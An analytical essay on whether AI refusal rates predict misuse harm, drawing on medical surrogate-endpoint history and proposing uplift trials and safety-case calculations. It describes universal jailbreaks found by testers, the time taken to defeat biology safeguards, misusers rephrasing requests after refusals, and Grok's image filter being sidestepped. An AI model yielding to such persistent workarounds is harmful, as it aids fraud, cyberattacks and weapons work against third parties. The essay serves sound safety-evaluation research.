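The argument is sound if the user can ask each question only once and has nowhere else to ask. With five tries at each question, the chance of getting all ten answers rises to about 73%. If textbooks or another model supply nine of the ten, the chance is 50% even with a single try. So the refusals that matter are those for steps the user can't get help with elsewhere, and a refusal rate averages those together with refusals of things anyone can look up. Two models with the same rate could offer very different protection if only one of them withholds the advice a project can't do without.

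### Testers and misusers

Doxazosin and aliskiren surprised doctors partly because evidence from some drugs and patients didn't carry over to others. Refusal rates measured by testers can similarly fail to carry over to misusers. Testers usually send each benchmark prompt as written, but a misuser who gets a refusal can change the question. Constantin reports that models that refuse a single question have complied under persistent questioning.

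How well refusal rate stands in for harm depends on how much of the harm comes from people who keep asking after a refusal. Suppose 900 misusers give up after one refusal, while another 100 keep going until they get an answer. If a safeguard change raises the refusal rate for single questions from 50% to 95%, the share of those questions answered falls by 90%, but the number of misusers who get help falls by only 74%, from 550 to 145. If each persistent misuser does ten times as much harm as a casual one, harm falls by only 28%.

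The Grok surge was mostly casual misuse. AI Forensics found that plain requests worked without any workaround. A benchmark of plain requests would have predicted that episode well, and refusing them would have stopped much of it. The same benchmark would have been less informative after Grok was restricted. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok would have scored almost perfectly on a test built from the requests that had made the news.

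### Hours of expert effort

Testers can better approximate a determined misuser by measuring how long it takes to defeat the safeguards. The AI Security Institute does this with its own experts, who look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many kinds of harmful requests. They have found one for every system they have tested.

Two leading systems were released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding an attack on the biological safeguards took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, roughly a fortyfold increase. Once found, the two attacks worked about equally well. Refusal rates could have completely hidden the difference in time, because both models might refuse nearly every plain request and both complied with most requests under attack.

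The effort needed to misuse a model is more closely tied to harm than a refusal rate is, because some people will give up rather than make that effort. An expert needed seven hours, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. It also argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Society gains that time even if every safeguard eventually fails.

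The fortyfold figure calls for caution because it compares one pair of models, both now old, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. The institute found much less progress outside biology, and some harmful requests got a direct answer without a jailbreak. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so part of the difference is work that someone else had done earlier. If the discoverer of the 7-hour attack published it, the next person would need only minutes until the developer fixed the problem, and nobody can fix a model that people have already downloaded. The institute also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Hours of effort are still a surrogate, because they don't measure most of the steps between getting an answer and causing harm.

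The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (*R*² of 0.097). Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into defenses.

### Training toward the benchmark

Developers put that work where they can see results, such as on a benchmark. If they train a model on prompts like the ones in the benchmark, or keep whichever version scores best, the score will rise. Part of the rise may be a real improvement in recognizing harmful requests. The rest comes from learning features of the benchmark, such as its common subjects and phrases, and doesn't help the model recognize harmful requests that look different. This can happen without anyone cheating. Public prompts also end up in the text that models learn from.

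The effect on the surrogate is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each safeguard change raises the refusal rate by *g* + *t* points, where *g* is real improvement and *t* comes from learning the list. If the effect on harm is proportional to *g*, and *g* and *t* vary independently from one change to the next, the trial-level association is

*R*² = Var(*g*) / [Var(*g*) + Var(*t*)].

While developers ignore the benchmark, *t* hardly varies. With variances of 9 for *g* and 1 for *t*, *R*² is 0.9, and the refusal rate is an excellent guide to which changes reduce harm. Once developers start training toward the benchmark, some changes teach the model a lot about the list and others teach it very little, so *t* varies more. If its variance rises to 21, *R*² falls to 0.3. Scores are higher, and the real improvements may be as large as before, but the refusal rate no longer identifies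 them reliably. In Schultzberg's example from commercial software, when *R*² fell from 0.9 to 0.3, the share of changes that the company had to test directly rose from 57% to 97%.

Medicine has an approximate parallel in treating patients to reach a target. People with diabetes tend to live longer if their blood sugar is lower. In the ACCORD trial, doctors used whatever combination of drugs it took to push about 5,000 patients toward a nearly normal level, and treated another 5,000 less aggressively. Blood sugar fell further in the first group, but 257 of its patients died, compared with 203 in the other. Researchers still disagree about why, but the association in ordinary patients didn't predict what would happen when doctors targeted blood sugar itself.

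It is still fine to train on harmful prompts, since that is how a model learns to refuse. A developer can check for the problem by having outsiders write new prompts on the same subjects and keep them secret until training is finished. If the model refuses 99% of the public list and 97% of the secret one, most of the improvement is probably real. If it refuses 99% and 70%, the higher figure mainly measures how well it learned the public list. The secret prompts also come from testers, though, so a good score on them doesn't show what persistent misusers could get.

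## What a validation study would require

Researchers have to give people a model and a task, and vary the model's safeguards, to learn what persistent people would get from the model and what they could do with that help. No published trial appears to have done this across a series of safeguard changes, though some contain part of the comparison. Participants in these trials don't commit crimes, so connecting uplift, the added ability a model gives people, to harm would require a different kind of data.

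### One trial with three arms

The basic trial would randomly assign participants to three groups, called arms. The first arm has the internet but no AI model, the second also has a model with its normal safeguards, and the third has the same model with the safeguards off. Everyone attempts the same proxy task, and graders who don't know the assignments decide who succeeded. The success rates in this table are invented.

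| Comparison | Success rates | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded model and internet | 40% and 10% | 30 points | Uplift without safeguards |
| Safeguarded model and internet | 20% and 10% | 10 points | Uplift that gets past the safeguards |
| Unguarded and safeguarded model | 40% and 20% | 20 points | Uplift the safeguards remove |

Here the safeguards remove two thirds of the uplift. With only the first two arms, a small difference could mean that the safeguards worked or that the model was never very useful for the task.

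Two large trials have each run two of the three arms. Active Site compared the internet with models whose safety classifiers were off. RAND's trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), gave guarded AI tools to half of 157 participants in a set of hacking exercises. Half of the AI users met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed people down, but without an unguarded arm nobody can tell how many successes they prevented. Active Site's results can't be used to estimate that number, because growing cells and breaking into computers are different tasks.

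A harmless task may also fail to trigger the safeguards. The virus in Active Site's trial isn't known to cause disease, so a filter designed to catch work on dangerous pathogens is unlikely to block questions about it, and the second and third arms could get identical help. The developer would have to build a version of the safeguards that treats the proxy subject as forbidden, then check that its refusal rate on that subject is close to the real version's rate on dangerous ones. Hacking exercises largely avoid this problem, since the same techniques work on practice machines and real ones.

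The safeguards also have to stay the same during the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. One of them had noticed that what was supposedly the same model refused far more often after an update, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. In a trial of safeguards, an update like that changes the treatment halfway through. The developer would need to supply a frozen version for the whole study.

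Payment is harder to get right. In the computer study of biology novices, Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing written tasks an hourly rate with no bonus, which gave them little reason to cheat. Hourly pay also gives people little reason to argue with a model that has refused them. A trial of safeguards should probably pay for success and tell participants they may reword their requests, then rely on monitoring to catch cheating. Active Site blocked AI sites on participants' devices and on the network, and only four of the 76 people in its internet group reported using AI tools anyway.

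### Letting participants switch models

The basic design forbids participants from switching to a competitor's model after a refusal. Outside the trial, people can switch, and this displacement may determine whether the refusal did any good. A second version of the trial would therefore give all three arms access to the same set of other models, including some that anyone can download. The first arm would then show what people can do without this developer's model.

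Suppose that with the menu available, 35% of people in the safeguarded arm succeed instead of 20%, while the unguarded arm stays at 40%. The safeguards now prevent 5 points of success instead of 20, so displacement has undone three quarters of their effect. Researchers could also use the logs to measure the share of refused participants who went elsewhere (*w* in the displacement formula) and how much the other models helped them (*d*′), neither of which can be estimated from published misuse cases.

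Hong and colleagues report that participants in Active Site's trial could switch freely among models from three companies. But everyone in the model group had the same choice of models, with the classifiers off, so the trial couldn't show where they would have turned after a refusal.

### How many people

The formula for the stroke trial also works here. With an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% two-sided error rate, it gives these figures.

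| Success rates to tell apart | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 5% and 2.5% | about 900 |
| 40% and 35% | about 1,470 |

The first three rows all describe a halving, but detecting it takes over ten times as many people when success is rare as when it is common. The last row is the switching example, so the more realistic trial also needs far more people.

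Task difficulty matters most in this calculation. Active Site planned for success rates close to those in the first row and got rates close to those in the third. With 80 people per arm, a real fall from 5% to 2.5% would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. Researchers can run a pilot to check whether a task is too hard before the main trial starts. They can also score progress through the stages of a task, as Hong and colleagues did, although people who get further may still not finish.

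Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting an effect because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. That raises the required sample from 80 people per arm to about 130, and from 900 to about 1,500. They also recommend planning for the smallest effect that would matter, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. From a baseline of 5%, about 75 people per arm would be enough to detect a fivefold uplift, but the same trial would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a doubling, which many people would want to know about.

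To show that almost no uplift gets past its safeguards, a developer needs a trial that rules out any uplift larger than a limit chosen in advance. A non-significant difference isn't enough. If 10% of participants succeed in both the internet and safeguarded arms, the trial needs about 450 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a true difference above 5 points with 95% confidence.

### Twenty safeguard changes

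A single trial tests one set of safeguards, so to learn whether refusal rates predict uplift, researchers would have to repeat it for many safeguard changes. In each trial, one arm would use the model from before the change and another the model from after it. Each trial would then provide one data point, consisting of the change in refusal rate and the change in uplift. Researchers can use these points to calculate the trial-level association and the surrogate threshold effect, with uplift in place of harm. They can leave out the internet arm, because its success rate cancels when one uplift is subtracted from the other.

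Testing 20 changes with two arms each would take 40 arms, which means 3,200 participants at 80 per arm or 36,000 at 900 per arm. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the smaller program would cost about $40 million and the larger one nearly $450 million. Both figures are probably overestimates, because most of the trial's costs were fixed and a computer task needs no laboratory.

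Researchers could also use some arms twice. If the changes are consecutive, the model after one change is the model before the next, so 21 arms cover 20 changes and the totals fall to 1,680 and 18,900. But a chance error in one arm would then shift two points on the graph in opposite directions, and the analysis has to allow for this.

Even with 3,200 people, or 80 per arm, the sampling error in each measured effect has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the true effects also have a standard deviation of 7 points, half of the variation in the measured effects is noise, and a true *R*² of 0.6 will look like 0.3. Schultzberg subtracts the expected noise before calculating *R*², but tests the method in simulations with 100 to 400 changes. With 100, the resulting decision rule still exceeded its 5% error target in a fifth of the simulated datasets.

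Even if each trial were enormous, the number of changes would limit how precisely the study could estimate *R*². With 20 changes and an observed *R*² of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.82. The observed value would have to be about 0.76 for the lower end to exceed 0.49, the threshold below which Germany's health technology agency rejects a surrogate. A study of 20 changes would be better at showing that a surrogate is bad. If the observed *R*² were 0.05, the upper end of the interval would be about 0.37, which is below that threshold.

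The changes must also differ enough in their effect on refusal rate. A developer whose model already refuses 98% of the requests on a list can't learn much from a series of changes that each add a fraction of a point. It could test versions of the model with the filter set at several thresholds, including versions it would never release. That would show how refusal rate relates to harm when the filter changes, but not whether the same relationship holds for new refusal training.

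Researchers also need to choose which measure of refusals to graph. Weidener and colleagues prefer Youden's *J*, which penalizes refusals of harmless prompts, to the overall refusal rate, but *J* may not predict uplift better. A misuser's project includes many ordinary requests, so refusing harmless prompts may reduce uplift for misusers even though it frustrates other users. Researchers should record refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately and see which predicts uplift.

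### Estimating risk from the time safeguards cost

Trials on this scale are expensive, so some researchers have looked for cheaper measurements that could stand in for them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) starts with the time it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level, and the one in this paper is for a hypothetical developer worried about novices attempting something catastrophic.

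Experts first write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. Paid testers then try to get the answers by any method they like, while the developer records how many they get and how long it takes. If the system would have banned a tester, the developer adds the time needed to get a new account. The result is *E*(*r*), the time someone must spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered.

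The next step turns time into risk. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time people are willing to invest, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*. The yearly risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral is the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience. Safeguards reduce it by wasting their time. If an unguarded model answers *Q* useful requests per day, a user has *r* answers after *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days, so

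*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*),

where *p*ₛ is the chance of success with the safeguarded model and *p*ᵤ the chance with the unguarded one. The model's contribution to risk is *R* with the safeguarded model minus *R* without any model.

In the invented example below, evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself, so everything takes twice as long.

| Time before giving up | Share of people | Success without the model | With unguarded model | With safeguarded model |
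|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 40% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

With ten attempts a year, the unguarded model adds 0.36 expected successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.10. The safeguards therefore remove about 72% of the added risk.

The weakest inputs are the number of attempts, the damage and the time people will invest, which all come from expert judgment. Errors in the first two don't affect the 72% figure, but they change the estimated risk proportionally. If 30% of people would persist for a year and only 30% gave up after a month, the risk added by the safeguarded model would nearly double, to 0.20 successes a year. A three-arm trial could provide better estimates of the chances of success, but only for projects of the same length as the trial.

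The calculation also suggests that the AI Security Institute's seven-hour jailbreak would delay someone with three months to spend by less than a day, if one method unlocks every answer. The delay would be longer if novices need far more time or the developer keeps fixing the vulnerability.

Clymer and colleagues describe their work as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made cautious. They assume that people keep making the same requests in the same order, however long it takes. The equation can therefore give people facing very strong safeguards a lower chance of success than people with no AI model at all, when in reality they would give up on the AI model and use other tools. They also assume that attempts are independent, although a published jailbreak would help everyone at once. They examine that case in a separate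 simulation, where the risk crosses the limit three months after a jailbreak appears, which is enough time for a developer that responds within one month. The method suits projects that take weeks, and they acknowledge that it works poorly when a few requests are enough to do serious harm.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose reusing old trials to predict the results of new ones. Researchers would take models that have already been through uplift trials and fit the equation

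*U* ~ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + βₙ*B*ₙ,

where each *B* is a benchmark score and each β is the change in the uplift ratio that goes with one more point on that benchmark. For a new model, they would enter its scores, read off the predicted uplift, and run a human trial only if the prediction crossed a threshold or as an occasional check.

There isn't enough data for a validation study yet. The trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list use different tasks and scoring, and the most comparable results cover very few models. On a virus-reconstruction task, for example, Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97 for three of its models. An equation that predicts uplift from two benchmark scores and a constant would fit those three results perfectly even if the benchmarks were irrelevant.

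The benchmarks also test a model alone, while uplift depends on the person using it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who had access to them, so a model can improve on the benchmark without its users improving as much. METR notes that models now outperform experts on most of the relevant biology benchmarks. Once several models score near the maximum, their scores differ too little to explain differences in uplift.

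To learn anything about safeguards, the researchers would need to add the refusal rate to the equation as another predictor. Its effect should depend on the model's ability, since a refusal hardly hinders a misuser if the model had nothing useful to offer. Ability would have to be measured on the model without safeguards. In one of their exercises, Zhang and colleagues gave refusals a score of zero, which is sensible for measuring what a user receives but makes a capable model that refuses look incapable. The researchers would also need to test each model under several safeguard settings. Otherwise, they might attribute differences to refusals that are due to something else about the companies that train their models to refuse.

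### Checking the proxy task

All of these methods depend on the proxy task resembling the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task with 18 numbers that measure features such as its complexity, the biology it requires, its materials and how easy it is to detect. A formula turns two such descriptions into a similarity score. Their check on pairs of safe and dangerous tasks would show how similar two tasks must be for the proxy to work.

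The worked example pairs making a harmless protein with planning to acquire dual-use biological materials. It gives the two tasks a similarity of 0.78, which implies an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. Both numbers are illustrative, and the 88% offers little reassurance because the same settings would give two tasks with zero similarity a 68% chance.

Real data would be expensive to collect. To have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing the recommended minimum correlation of 0.25 from zero, researchers would need about 120 pairs of tasks. That means about 240 measurements of uplift, half of them on the target tasks.

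The check is much more practical for cybersecurity and fraud than for biology. In cybersecurity, researchers can build a private copy of a company's network and let participants attack it, which is nearly the same task as the real crime. For fraud, they could send simulated scam messages to consenting participants. If easy exercises fail to predict uplift on these more realistic tasks, there is less reason to trust a similar proxy in biology, where nobody can run the comparison. If the exercises do predict uplift, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the same holds in biology.

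### From uplift to harm

Even if refusal rates predicted uplift, researchers would still have to use events outside any trial to show that less uplift leads to less harm.

A validation study could start with incident records. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat-intelligence teams build a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. If it included dates and model versions, researchers could check whether attacks fell after a safeguard change. The main source of bias is which attacks get recorded. Suppose there are 200 attacks in the months before a change, and investigators connect half of them to a model. Afterward there are again 200, but refused users have scattered to other services and investigators connect only 30%. The database would show a fall from 100 attacks to 60, even though the total number of attacks stayed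 the same.

Counting harm from the victims' side avoids that bias, because banks and police record fraud whether or not anyone knows that a model was involved. But those totals include fraud that would have happened anyway, so the safeguard in the earlier fraud example lowered the total by only about 4%. Detecting a 4% fall takes roughly 9,600 incidents in each period, even if nothing else affects the count. Fraud is common enough for that, but other things, such as new banking rules and the time of year, also affect the count.

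Staggered rollouts can help separate a safeguard's effect from other influences on harm. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased product launches an underused source of experiments, because companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway. A developer could phase in a safeguard change by region. If monthly fraud by users in the first regions falls from 100 cases to 80, while fraud by users in the regions still waiting falls from 100 to 90, the estimated effect is 10 fewer cases a month, because the waiting regions suggest that fraud would have fallen by 10 without the change.

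That estimate is biased if the company starts with the regions where misuse is rising fastest, or if misusers in those regions borrow accounts from elsewhere. Random assignment solves only the first problem. The developer assigns the safeguard by the misuser's location, while police record the crime by the victim's, and in online fraud the two are often in different countries. Investigators would have to trace enough cases back to their source to match the crimes to the safeguard in place there. A safeguard change released together with a more capable model is unsuitable because its effect can't be separated from the model's.

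Comparing providers doesn't require any of them to cooperate with a rollout, but it has the worst bias. Suppose two companies each have 500 fraudsters among their users. One starts refusing more, and 300 of its fraudsters move to the other. The stricter company now has 200 and the more permissive one 800, so refusals appear to have worked, even though there are still 1,000 fraudsters. Fraudsters who switch companies instead of stopping make refusals look more effective in this comparison. A better measure would add up misuse across providers before and after one of them changed its safeguards. This would require companies to share data, and would still miss misuse of models running on private computers.

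### Ethics, secrecy, speed and rarity

Researchers can't recruit criminals and shouldn't teach volunteers dangerous skills, so they can't run a direct trial of misuse. They could still use the three-arm design with harmless tasks. Active Site had approval from an ethics board, gave participants the models only during supervised hours, and asked biosecurity and national security experts to assess the risks of publishing. It would be wrong to remove protections from a random group of real users to see what happened. Randomly choosing who gets a new protection first is much easier to defend if the developer already planned to introduce it in stages.

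Studies are kept secret partly because they contain dangerous details and partly to protect commercial interests. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published for one reason or the other. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't say whether participants had a day or a week. However, the graph of safeguard changes requires little information from each trial, mainly the two measured effects, their margins of error and the type of change, and none of this would help anyone build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register of study plans. If developers had to register every trial before it began, they couldn't quietly leave out the ones in which more refusals made no difference.

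New models may also arrive before a trial of the old ones is finished. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. Active Site's four-person team spent more than a year on its trial, and four leading models came out while it was running. RAND published its hacking trial in May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI available in April had made such attacks much more widely accessible than the 2025 models had.

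A relationship between refusals and uplift might hold for later models, but only continued testing would show whether it did. METR's post proposes a large trial every six months, or a continuous one that recruits new participants as new models appear. If two safeguard changes were tested every six months, testing 20 would take five years. According to the post, relying on cheaper tests between trials is acceptable only if the developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model.

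Rarity is the one objection that better organization can't overcome. If a type of attack happened once a decade, detecting a halving would take about 470 years of observation under each policy. For biological weapons, researchers can measure uplift on proxy tasks and the time that safeguards add, but the rest requires judgment, which they can at least make explicit. For example, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues put the risk of a major outbreak at 1.3% if half of the model group completed the core tasks in a repeat of Active Site's trial. When 65 of the forecasters learned the real results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. But fraud and ordinary hacking have enough victims to test the whole chain from refusal to harm.

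## What a refusal figure can justify before validation

Developers release new models every few months, long before anyone could finish the studies needed to link refusals to harm. Drug regulators have a similar problem with deadly diseases, because a trial that counts deaths can take years and patients may not live that long. The US addresses this with accelerated approval, which let Ocaliva and Makena go on sale before their confirmatory trials had finished.

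### From the AIDS protests to the 2022 reforms

The program began with AIDS. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* recounts that in 1987 the FDA created ways for patients to get experimental drugs outside trials. Activists wanted much more, and the following year ACT UP protested at the agency to demand faster access to promising drugs. A week later, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after mid-stage trials, according to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*.

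FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) turned this into a general rule. It covers drugs that treat serious illnesses and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment. The company has to prove in well-controlled trials that its drug affects the surrogate, but the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run trials to confirm that benefit, and the FDA expected that these would usually be underway at approval. If they fail, or the company doesn't pursue them diligently, the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure than usual.

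One commenter objected that the draft let belief replace evidence. The FDA conceded that surrogates can mislead, citing CAST as its main example, but replied that companies were likely to persuade it only when the disease was particularly severe, the surrogate was well supported, or both.

Enforcement was weak at first. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA had never used its expedited withdrawal power, even where a company had left a required study unfinished for nearly 13 years. Congress strengthened the program in 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA must now set the conditions of any required study, which can include enrollment targets and a completion date, by the day it approves the drug. It can also require the study to start before approval. FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory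 trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) describes draft guidance from December 2024 and January 2025 on how the agency would use these powers.

Some evidence suggests that starting a confirmatory trial early shortens the wait for full approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval. The median wait was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, so the early start probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

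### Avastin for breast cancer

Avastin (bevacizumab) is a Genentech drug that slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumor. After the FDA approved it for colorectal cancer in 2004, Genentech sought approval for breast cancer that had spread. Its evidence was a trial called E2100, in which women took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without Avastin. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until a tumor grows past a set threshold or the patient dies. Avastin extended the median by 5.5 months, but the trial didn't show that women taking it lived longer.

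*Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail what followed. In December 2007, the FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval. Doctors and patients in E2100 knew who was taking Avastin, which could have influenced judgments about whether a tumor had grown. An independent review confirmed a benefit, but it had incomplete data for 10% of patients, and 34% had dropped out of follow-up. The FDA approved the drug anyway in February 2008, on condition that further trials supported it.

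| Trial | Chemotherapy | Patients | Gain in median progression-free survival | Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 722 | 5.5 months | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 736 | 0.9 months | 1.00 (0.76–1.32) |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 615 | 2.9 months | 0.88 (0.69–1.13) |
| RIBBON-1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 622 | 1.2 months | 1.11 (0.86–1.43) |

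The two later trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, found much smaller gains on the surrogate. Another review, *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*, puts the AVADO gain at 1.9 months. Every confidence interval for death includes 1, so none of the trials established that Avastin extended life. None found a better quality of life. Across the three trials, 37% of women on Avastin had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 23% of those on chemotherapy alone.

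In July 2010, the advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove the approval. Genentech demanded a hearing, which was held over two days in June 2011. About 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer had been taking the drug when the FDA began the withdrawal, and most of the roughly 450 public submissions asked the agency to keep the approval. Some survivors called themselves "super-responders" and credited Avastin with keeping them alive. They could have been right, since a drug with no average effect on survival can still help some people, but nobody could identify those people in advance. A member of another survivors' group pointed out that women who had bled severely on the drug weren't there to testify.

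The panel voted 6 to 0 for removal, and one patient accused it of "killing 17,000 women with one vote". FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval that November. KFF Health News' *FDA Pulls Approval Of Avastin For Breast Cancer* quotes her finding of "no benefit to breast cancer patients that would justify its risks".

In a survey of 564 health professionals, most of them oncologists, 48% disagreed with the FDA that the smaller gains justified withdrawal. A leading group of US cancer centers voted 24 to 0 to continue recommending Avastin with paclitaxel because it delayed tumor growth. Nine of the 27 members of the group's breast cancer panel received financial support from Genentech, although Vitry and colleagues don't know whether this affected the vote. Doctors could still prescribe Avastin after the withdrawal because it remained on the market for other cancers, but its use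 for breast cancer had already fallen by 63% shortly before the withdrawal became official.

A later trial, MERiDiAN, repeated the E2100 combination and found a gain of 2.2 months. Avastin does seem to delay tumor growth, but probably by less than E2100 suggested. Karst (2011), in *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*, notes that progression-free survival was also the main outcome in both confirmatory trials, so the FDA was largely checking a surrogate against itself. Testing a model on a new list of harmful prompts would be a similar check. It could show that the first refusal rate was inflated, but not that refusals prevent harm.

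### How often the bargain pays off

Most cancer drugs approved on surrogates haven't been shown to extend life, although the share depends on which approvals you count. Chen, Haslam and Prasad (2020), in *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval*, found 194 US approvals based on surrogates from 1992 to 2019, of which only 89 were accelerated and the other 105 were regular. In 64 cases, the FDA was accepting the surrogate for that type of cancer for the first time, and in 39 of those 64, the surrogate had no documented correlation with survival. The 61% figure that Weir and Taylor cite therefore covers only these 64 first uses, not all 194 approvals.

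Other researchers followed the drugs after approval. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) reports that, a median of 4.4 years after 36 approvals based on surrogates, trials had shown longer survival for five drugs and no improvement for 18, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) counts patients instead of drugs, using data from Medicare, the US insurance program for older people.

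| Source | Group | Longer survival shown |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp and Prasad | 36 drugs approved on surrogates | 5 (14%) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 102 accelerated approvals later made full | 34 (33%) |
| Naci and colleagues | 178,708 Medicare patients given drugs under accelerated approval | 80,885 (45%) |

These figures may understate the benefits. Patients often take other drugs after their cancer progresses, which can hide a real survival gain. A drug can also be worthwhile because it makes people feel better, but of the 18 drugs without a survival gain in Kemp and Prasad's group, only one had clearly improved quality of life.

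Trials that use surrogate endpoints also tend to exaggerate effects, by a ratio of 1.46 in the analysis that Ciani and colleagues cite (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04). If a typical trial measuring a patient outcome found that treatment multiplied the odds of a good result by 1.2, a comparable surrogate trial would report about 1.75. The interval is wide and the ratio is an average over medical trials, so dividing an improvement in refusals by 1.46 would not give a reliable estimate of the fall in harm.

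Measuring the true endpoint isn't enough if the trial is too small or badly designed. *Implications of Oncology Trial Design and Uncertainties in Efficacy-Safety Data* (Trapani, Tay-Teo and colleagues, 2022) describes olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma. In a mid-stage trial, median survival was 11.8 months longer for patients who took it. A larger trial found no survival benefit, and the drug left the market.

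### The cost of waiting

The argument for accelerated approval is that patients can also die waiting for a drug. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave Medicare patients 76,164 additional years of life between 2012 and 2022. Patients would have lost those years under a rule that required proof of longer survival before any sale. But three approvals, for drugs against melanoma and lung cancer, account for 68% of the total. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion on early access, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, and 17% of the patients received drugs for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew.

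Defenders of the program see the failures as an expected consequence of faster approval. Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, who all worked for the drug company Amgen, count 278 accelerated approvals in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (2022). The FDA had converted half of these to full approval, and 12% had been withdrawn. Of the 171 cases with a final result, 81% ended in full approval. This doesn't mean that 81% helped patients live longer, because more than half of accelerated approvals also used a surrogate in the confirmatory trial.

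Weir and Taylor, statisticians with no stake in a particular drug, also recommend more conditional approvals, provided that later trials measure outcomes that matter to patients. The evidence supports that position better than either banning surrogates or trusting them. A few early approvals were very valuable, and nobody could have known for certain which ones when the FDA granted them.

### Safeguard changes and model releases

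The same reasoning works fairly well for a safeguard change, which is the equivalent of the drug. If a new filter raises refusals of harmful requests and hardly affects legitimate ones, a developer should usually adopt it without waiting years for proof that it reduces harm. The filter may prevent little harm, but the developer can remove it, and it is likely to hinder defenders only slightly if over-refusal is low.

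Releasing a more capable model is a different decision, because the developer uses the refusal rate to argue that safeguards will make a new danger acceptable. This is like approving a more toxic drug because its antidote did well on a blood test. If the surrogate is wrong, the release causes additional harm, whereas an added filter would only be useless. That harm also falls on people who never agreed to the release, such as victims of fraud or cyberattacks, while a woman who took Avastin accepted a risk to herself in the hope of living longer.

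Developers can reply that delay also does harm, for example to patients who would benefit from faster medical research or companies that could have fixed their software sooner. This is a good argument for releasing a model that does something important that existing models can't, but a much weaker one for a model that only slightly improves on them. The FDA's rule similarly requires a meaningful advantage over existing treatment, though such requirements are easy to interpret too loosely. Kemp and Prasad cite a review that found 237 cancer uses described as an "unmet medical need", some of which already had ten recommended treatments.

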